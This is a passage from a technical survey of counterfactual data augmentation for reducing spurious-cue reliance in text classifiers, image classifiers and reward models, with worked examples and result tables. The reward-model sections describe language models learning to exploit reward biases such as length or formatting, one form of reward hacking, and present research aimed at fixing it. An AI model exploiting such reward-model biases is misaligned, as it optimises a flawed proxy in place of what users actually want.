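Dixit and colleagues' edits made up only about 7 per cent of the training reviews, so a cue would keep about 87 per cent of its covariance with the label. That calculated drop is too small to explain the whole benefit, which probably came mostly from the new wording. Wrong labels affected less than 3 per cent of the data, so they could do little damage.

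Machines can also help people write better edits. In a study by Dixit and colleagues, crowd workers who saw retrieved sentences while editing inference pairs made more varied edits and repeated less of the original wording.

### Training on the pair

Ordinary training treats an original and its edited copy as separate examples, but some researchers have also tried to use the link between them.

Teney and colleagues' 2020 method, gradient supervision, penalises any angle between the model's gradient and the edit. Suppose an edit changes only the praise in a review, but the model's gradient is 2 for praise and 1 for genre. The angle is about 27 degrees, and the model can remove it only by reducing the genre component to zero.

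*PairCFR* puts each original in the same training batch as its copy and combines two losses:

total loss = λ × contrastive loss + (1 − λ) × cross-entropy.

The cross-entropy term rewards the model for giving the correct label. For an original and another example with the same label, the contrastive term is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ],

averaged over all such examples in the batch. Here s⁺ is the similarity between the model's representations of the two examples. Each s⁻ is the original's similarity to an example with a different label, including its own edited copy, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose s⁺ is 0.8, the similarity to the copy is 0.9, the similarity to one other review is 0.1, and τ is 0.5. The loss is then 0.90, and it falls to 0.40 if training reduces the similarity to the copy to 0.1.

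The other reviews in the batch differ from the original in more than the edited words, which encourages the model to keep using the rest of the text. But the contrastive loss does not distinguish unedited robust features from spurious cues, so it may make the model rely on both again.

*PairCFR* compared several methods using equal amounts of training data. The table gives average accuracy on outside tests, in per cent.

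| Training method | Sentiment, BERT | Sentiment, RoBERTa | Inference, BERT | Inference, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 85.4 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary data, better of two contrastive methods | 86.4 | 89.5 | 52.4 | 65.9 |
| Human edits | 86.3 | 87.7 | 52.7 | 63.8 |
| Human edits with gradient supervision | 86.6 | 88.2 | 54.2 | 65.1 |
| Human edits with the constraints from *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* | 86.3 | 89.0 | 54.8 | 64.7 |
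| Human edits with *PairCFR* | 87.7 | 89.9 | 55.6 | 66.8 |

One of the two constraints in the fifth row is used to find features that predict the label in both the originals and the copies. The other keeps the unedited part of each pair similar in the model's representation. PairCFR has the highest average in every column, but contrastive training on ordinary data gave RoBERTa most of the same gain. For BERT on the inference task, contrastive training without edits had no effect, so the edited pairs contributed more of the gain.

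In another experiment, T5 trained on 8,300 original and edited inference pairs averaged 64.5 per cent on five outside tests, compared with 61.2 per cent after training on 20,000 ordinary pairs. Most of the difference came from a test of reliance on word overlap, where the scores were 67.1 and 52.9. The averages on the other four tests were 63.9 and 63.3.

All of these experiments used human edits. In a faulty machine-written pair, the change may be unrelated to the label. A loss that trains the model to respond to that change could do more harm than ordinary training on the same pair.

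### Rewriting only the cue

The edits described so far change whatever makes the label correct. In their clinical-notes experiments, Feder and colleagues instead keep the diagnosis and change only the caregiver's style. Their main method works with vectors that represent the notes and doesn't generate text.

The method estimates what another caregiver would have written at a patient's discharge. It starts with the patient's last progress note and finds a similar patient who had the same caregiver at first but whose discharge summary the other caregiver wrote. It then adds the difference between the matched patient's two note vectors to the first patient's progress note vector. For example, if the matched patient's vector moved from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and the first patient's progress note is at (1, 2), the estimated summary is at (3, 2). This assumes the change between notes would be the same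 for both patients.

Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from a Boston hospital and tested them on notes from other institutions. For finding medical conditions, their method raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. For finding private details left in anonymised notes, it raised the F1 score on outside data from 66.9 to 71.9. Reweighting the original notes raised the score to 70.0, while asking a language model for more examples without matching patients lowered it slightly, to 66.5. On notes from the original hospital, the method barely changed this score (79.7 against 79.3).

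They also tested restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that mentions of food correlated with the overall rating, then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews as if the reviewer had said more or less about the food. On reviews where that link no longer held, adding the rewrites raised accuracy from 64 to 75 per cent, while reweighting raised it to 68. Rewriting each review in the style of a randomly chosen one lowered accuracy to 62 per cent, but using the style of one with similar ratings raised it to 70. The food rewrites may have done best partly because there were more of them, 2,537 against about 1,000 for each of the other two rewriting methods.

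### Measuring what a reward model rewards

Current language models learn partly from reward models, which score answers in place of people. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. If people tended to prefer longer or better-formatted answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting, and the language model will then learn to write that way. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models did little better than chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

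To measure how much length affects a reward model's scores, researchers can have a language model shorten each answer and compare the scores before and after. This is better than comparing the average scores of long and short answers, because long answers may also be more accurate. The rewrite may change other things too, which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for by rewriting twice.

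Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and deducts 1 for typing errors. A negative answer with errors scores −1. A language model rewrites the answer to be positive but also corrects the errors, so the rewrite scores 2. The difference of 3 points overstates the effect of sentiment. If the language model then makes the rewrite negative again, the result has no errors and scores 0. The two rewrites differ by 2 points, which is the correct effect of sentiment.

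Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score is independent of the attribute being studied. It would fail, for instance, if the language model made answers longer when making them positive but not when making them negative.

*DynaCF* (2026) uses rewrites to measure sensitivity to style for each pair in the training data. It removes features such as formatting or wordiness from the preferred answer and measures how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes. For example, if the preferred answer scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3, the lead is 2 points. If removing bullet points lowers the preferred answer's score to 2.5, the lead changes by 2.5 points and the preference reverses. When no valid rewrite is available, the method sets the sensitivity to zero, so a zero can also mean that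 the sensitivity could not be measured.

### Training reward models with both kinds of edit

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) combine edits that should change the preference with comparisons that should not change it. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then makes a poor answer better or a good answer worse on one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

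For the second kind, their method, Crome, pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the reward model should score them equally, however different their length or style. The answers themselves don't change, which avoids the risk that a rewrite meant to alter only the style will also alter the content. The method also doesn't require anyone to list the spurious cues in advance.

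If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ converts it into a probability, the loss for a preference is −log σ(Δ), and the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The tie loss is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0. If the reward model gives the longer answer 2 extra points, the loss rises to 1.13.

Crome also filters its data in almost the opposite way to *AutoCAD*. It keeps the generated pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or has low confidence on, because training on them helps most. The correctly labelled amazing horror film example would therefore stay in the data. But a mislabelled pair can also look like a mistake by the reward model, so the labels need a separate check.

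The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method of augmenting preference data.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Srivastava and colleagues tested six combinations of base model and type of reward model. Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's, and its safety score was higher in all six. Crome scored lower than RRM on hard chat questions in three of the six.

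Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. But its accuracy was still about 20 per cent lower on the altered inputs than on RewardBench, compared with about 22 per cent lower for RRM.

Some of the gain may come from knowledge in Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that wrote the edits. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's average lead over RRM fell by about half, from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues still take the remaining lead as evidence that the method doesn't depend on a strong model to write the edits.

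They also used each reward model to choose the best of several answers and had GPT-4 compare the choices. With 4 answers to choose from, Crome's choice won 28 per cent of the comparisons with an ordinary reward model and lost 14 per cent. With 32, it won 45 per cent and lost 22 per cent. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so the difference grew because there were fewer ties.

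Adding the tied comparisons improved results over using only the edits that change quality. Ties made by pairing answers with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. Ties made by having a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping its original style, did better on the altered inputs. This may be because a reward model can learn to ignore style in useless answers and still reward it in useful ones.

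### When length matters

Other recent methods reduce reliance on style without generating counterfactuals for training. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a question's intent from an answer, and use its errors to make the reward model rely less on features unrelated to the question. The decoder picked the shorter and less flattering candidates with 87.7 per cent accuracy. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score on mathematical answers hardly varied with answer length.

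Ignoring length is reasonable in mathematics, where a long proof is no more correct than a short one, but can be wrong elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two earlier methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. According to the paper, correcting one bias can also push the language model towards exploiting another. Shortening an answer preserves its quality only if the user didn't need the removed detail, so the writer of a label-preserving edit has to consider the question as well as the answer.

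## Can a model's counterfactuals be used to find and correct its reliance on spurious cues?

To rewrite only a spurious cue, a developer has to know what the cue is, and a classifier's own counterfactuals can sometimes reveal it. If the toy film classifier's output flips when a review is edited to describe a horror film instead of a romance, the developer learns that genre affects the output. The developer can also label the edited review "positive" and add it to the training data, which lacked such examples. Several recent methods train classifiers this way, mostly on images.

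### Making a realistic image that flips a classifier

On images, a search like Wachter's usually produces invisible noise, because an image has so many pixels. A 128 by 128 colour image has 49,152 values. Suppose moving one value across its whole range changes the classifier's score by 0.01 on average. Shifting every value by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, can then raise the score by 49,152 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 1.9 points. That may be enough to change the label without visibly changing the picture.

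A generative model restricts the search to realistic changes. Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. The diffusion model also tends to remove patterns that real images don't contain, so a search that passes its edits through the model has to change something visible, such as a mouth.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used a generator of this kind called Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). Even realistic images can exploit small local errors in a classifier, so SCE trains a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients and uses those gradients instead. It is also designed to change one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals for the same image, each must change something the earlier ones did not.

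One of their classifiers had to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They had added a watermark to every photograph, bold on most of the smiling faces and faint on most of the others. One counterfactual for an unsmiling face changed the mouth into a smile. Another kept the mouth the same and made the watermark bolder. Both edits moved the classifier towards "smiling", but the second, like the edit in the amazing horror film example, did not change the true label.

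### Retraining with a teacher

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use these images to correct the classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), needs a teacher who can recognise the classes. Each round has four steps:

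1. For each image, the generator makes a counterfactual to which the classifier gives a different label.
2. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the new image joins the training data with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the larger dataset.

Suppose the training data contain 392 unsmiling faces with a faint watermark and 8 with a bold one. If the generator makes the watermark bolder on each of the 392, the teacher will label all the new images "not smiling", and the number of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark will grow from 8 to 400. If the same happens in reverse for the smiling faces, the watermark will no longer predict the label.

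CFKD has the teacher check the edits, whereas *AutoCAD* had the biased classifier check its own. The classifier's mistakes then become the most useful examples in CFKD. Delzer and Bender discard the counterfactuals whose true class changed, which they expect to fall mostly into groups that are already large.

The teacher can be a person or another model. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which introduced the method, provided a web page with buttons for human teachers. In principle, a teacher's occasional mistakes do no more harm than wrong labels in ordinary training.

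Bender and colleagues decide when to stop retraining by using feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals for validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. They can't use ordinary validation accuracy for this because the validation images usually contain the same misleading cue. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 counterfactuals before retraining and 80 of 100 afterwards, the classifier now relies more on the features that the teacher considers relevant.

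Other methods use heatmaps that mark which parts of an image influenced the output. Bender and colleagues argue that heatmaps can miss a classifier's sensitivity to an object's size or an image's overall colour, and can't mark something that is absent. A counterfactual can change the size or colour, or add what is absent.

### A test with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting a biased classifier. Two rebalance groups, which are combinations of class and cue, such as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC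 removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

The comparison used five tasks:

- **Squares:** judge the brightness of a small square, with the background's brightness as the cue.
- **Smiling:** recognise a smile, with the watermark as the cue.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue.
- **Camelyon17:** detect breast cancer metastases in tissue, with each hospital's colour cast as the cue.
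- **Follicles:** recognise how mature an ovarian follicle is, with its size as the cue.

Every dataset except Follicles had only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the label in 98 per cent of the images of each class. In the asymmetric versions, only one class had this imbalance. Each rare group had 8 training and 2 validation images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst), rounded to the nearest per cent. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

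| Task | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 2 | 5 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 88 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12 | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 | 78 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1 | 2 | 43 | 14 | 65 | 84 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 41 | 42 | 43 | 56 | 66 | 68 |
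| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9 | 23 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 46 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42 | 61 | 76 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
| Follicles | 48 | 71 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

CFKD came first in four of the nine rows and averaged 63 per cent, compared with 61 for RR-ClArC. It came first in six rows on the average of the four groups' accuracies.

But few developers have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images with similar heatmaps so that a person can see which groups reflect a cue. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and for neither version of Blond. With these labels, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell from 32.6 to 12.6 per cent on symmetric Smiling. On Follicles it fell from 66.7 to 45.8 per cent, below that of the uncorrected classifier. CFKD's results stayed the same because it doesn't use group labels.

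The tiny groups also made it hard to choose good settings. With only two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so a bad setting can score 100 per cent by luck. This mainly hurt P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings to choose. DFR was limited instead because, in most cases, the classifier had already memorised the 32 images available for retraining. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it achieved the best worst-group accuracy. CFKD's advantage might therefore be smaller with more data.

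The comparison also favoured CFKD because its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Anyone who already had such a classifier could use it instead of CFKD. In practice the teacher would be a person, who would have to judge 4,000 images, four for each of the 1,000 originals. Labelling the watermark in 1,000 photographs would take fewer decisions, but only someone who already suspected the watermark would do it. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

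CFKD's one clear failure was on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. The generated tissue images looked realistic to Delzer and Bender, but without a pathologist's training they couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

Unlike reweighting, CFKD can work even when a rare group has no examples. According to Delzer and Bender, the 2023 experiments succeeded when the cue matched the label in every training image.

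### Faster generators

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reports that SCE generated about 0.02 images per second on Squares, while the paper's own generator, DiDAE, generated about 64. At those rates, 4,000 images would take SCE more than two days and DiDAE about a minute.

DiDAE is faster because it calculates each edit directly instead of searching for it. A large pretrained network such as CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, z. A dictionary then supplies directions in that space, each of which ideally corresponds to one visible feature, such as hair colour. If w·z approximates the classifier's score, the step along direction v that exactly reverses the score is

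δ = −2 · (w·z) / (w·v) · v.

If w = (2, 1) and z = (1, 1), the score is 3. Moving z along (1, 0) gives (−2, 1), and moving it along (0, 1) gives (1, −5). Both score −3, so each move flips the classifier's output by changing a different feature. A diffusion model then turns each new z into an image.

DiDAE's images were less reliable than SCE's. Bender and Morik counted an image as successful if it flipped the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, which excludes noise that fools only one network. On Squares, 17.5 per cent of DiDAE's images and 36.0 per cent of SCE's succeeded. Retraining with DiDAE's images closed 76 to 83 per cent of the gap to perfect average group accuracy, depending on the dictionary, compared with 89 per cent for SCE. Using a diffusion model is not enough by itself, since two older diffusion methods, DiME and ACE, had success rates of 6 per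 cent and zero, and retraining on their images closed none of the gap.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by keeping each edit within the range found in real data, which would probably rule out a jump from 1 to −5. It also ranks the directions by how often moving along them changes the classifier's prediction, so the teacher can judge a whole direction instead of every image.

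They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. Of the dictionary's 6,144 directions, "trains" dominated the photographs, but it does not separate the two classes. The ranking instead revealed a direction labelled "tracks", and 40 edits along it flipped the classifier's prediction. The edited images showed that this direction represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. One round of retraining raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent, which removed about a fifth of the remaining error.

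Judging a whole direction saves a lot of work, but it assumes the direction changes the same feature in every image. If the "tracks" direction sometimes also changed the body of the car, one decision could mislabel many images.

### Finding cues in text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for spurious cues in text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that seem irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" in the second sentence. The method runs these programs on thousands of examples and uses statistical tests to select the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.

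A cue can correlate with the label without affecting a particular model, so two further tests check whether the model relies on it. The first uses examples where the cue is present but the label it usually goes with is wrong. Suppose "never" usually goes with "contradicts". A model that relies on the word will often answer "contradicts" for non-contradictory pairs that contain it. If it does so for 30 per cent of those pairs but only 10 per cent of pairs without the word, and the difference is statistically significant, the cue goes on to the second test.

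Pairs with "never" may differ from other pairs in other ways too, so the second test edits the pairs themselves. GPT-4o removes the pattern while trying to preserve the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls significantly, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the cue. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept their label.

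They found ten cues in the inference dataset MNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its presence multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten. Correlations in the data would not have reliably shown which cues these models had learned.

In film reviews, the strongest cues were sentiment words, and BERT passed the test on all 13 that Ravuru and Srivastava could check. They expected this, because such words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. But the test only replaces a word with something of similar meaning, so it can't show whether a model scores "amazing" the same way even in "supposed to be amazing", which is the fault at issue in the competency account.

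UNMASK uses the edits only to verify cues. To correct the classifier, it runs the programs on the training data to create group labels, then applies methods such as DFR. With the best correction method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6. For toxic comments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent, compared with 70.1 in earlier work with hand-labelled groups. Six of the ten cues in the comments were words for groups of people, such as religions, but the search missed "male" and "female".

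It is less clear whether verification improves the correction. Dropping the one toxicity cue that failed the strictest edit test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7 to 71.8 per cent, but this gain is smaller than the variation of about 2 points between repeated runs. RoBERTa showed no consistent benefit. The edit test is more useful for identifying what a model relies on.

### Learning from deliberately wrong labels

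CFKD depends on a teacher to correct the labels, but a classifier can also learn from counterfactuals with wrong labels. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) altered each training photograph until a classifier gave it a target label, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those target labels. For example, a photograph of a landbird that had been altered until the first classifier called it a waterbird was labelled as a waterbird in the new training set. The new classifier labelled 86.5 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 87.6 per cent after ordinary training.

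This works because the researchers chose the target labels at random, so only the alteration to each photograph predicts its new label. The alteration consists of features that the first classifier associates with the target class. Suppose the first classifier is linear with weights w, and each alteration is a step of length t along w towards the target label (+1 or −1). If we multiply each altered input by its label and take the average, the original photographs cancel out and t·w remains. The new classifier therefore learns weights that point in the same direction as the first one's.

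The cancellation requires random target labels. Sadiku and colleagues formally define the method with targets that are always wrong, so with two classes the original bird would perfectly predict the opposite label. Random targets avoid this, but about half of them will be correct.

The argument explains why the new classifier works but not why it should be less biased, since a copy of the first classifier would have the same faults. In the WaterBirds dataset, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Worst-group accuracy was 65.0 per cent after ordinary training and 56.6 to 63.0 per cent after training on three kinds of alteration that did not have to look plausible. It was 76.1 per cent when the alterations had to resemble the target class and change few pixels. These requirements may have favoured changes to the bird over changes to the background, and heatmaps of the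 new classifier are consistent with that explanation.

On a second dataset, where big dogs appear mostly outdoors and small dogs mostly indoors, training with plausible alterations did not outperform ordinary training. The evidence that the method removes spurious correlations therefore comes mainly from one dataset.

### Counterfactual Training

*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to improve a classifier's explanations, whereas the methods discussed so far use them to improve its answers. During training, the method repeatedly searches for counterfactuals and adds two main penalties to the usual loss.

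The first penalty is s(x′) − s(x⁺), where s is the network's score for the target class, x′ is a counterfactual and x⁺ is a real example of that class. If a counterfactual loan applicant scores 5 and a real approved applicant scores 4, the penalty is 1. Training lowers the counterfactual's score and raises the real applicant's, so later searches have to produce applicants who look more like real ones.

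The second penalty uses the unfinished counterfactuals that each search produces along the way. While every feature is still close to its original value, the input counts as an adversarial example, and the penalty trains the network to give it the original label. The search produces these examples with almost no extra computation.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training of the same small networks on nine datasets. By one measure, counterfactuals became 6 to 59 per cent more plausible on seven of them. The networks trained with the new method also resisted adversarial attacks much better. On some datasets, stronger attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero, while the new network's accuracy fell much less. Each penalty improved robustness by itself, and using both gave the most consistent results. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on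 one credit dataset, where it fell substantially.

This robustness also helps with the original problem of invisible noise. If tiny changes no longer flip the output, a counterfactual requires larger ones. With handwritten digits, the new network's counterfactuals were recognisable as other digits, unlike the ordinary network's.

Users can also list features that a person cannot change, such as age, and the first penalty then ignores them. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier relatively less sensitive to such a feature, under assumptions that include uncorrelated features within each class. In the neural networks, sensitivity to age fell clearly on two of four real datasets but rose on another, from 0.16 to 0.71. A network could also use a substitute for age, such as years of employment. The study did not measure worst-group accuracy, so the networks' resistance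 to adversarial attacks does not show that they rely less on spurious cues in general.

### What has to be known in advance

| Method | What someone has to provide | Can the cue be unknown at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Labels showing which examples contain the cue | Only if another tool, such as SpRAy, finds it |
| CFKD | The true class of each edited image | Yes, if the generator can change the cue |
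| DiDAE with ranked directions | A judgement on each influential direction | Yes, if the dictionary contains the cue |
| UNMASK | No human labels beyond the usual ones | Yes, if a short program can detect the cue |
| Training on wrong labels | Nothing about the cue | Yes, but nothing directs the training against it |
| Counterfactual Training | A list of protected features | No |

Methods that don't require the cue to be specified in advance still need a way to recognise it when it appears. CFKD and DiDAE rely on the teacher's knowledge of the task, while UNMASK relies on a language model to judge whether an edit has preserved the correct label. If the teacher or language model makes the same mistake as the classifier, the classifier will keep relying on the cue.

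Some tasks, such as judging invented loan applicants, have no suitable teacher, because nobody can check the true label.
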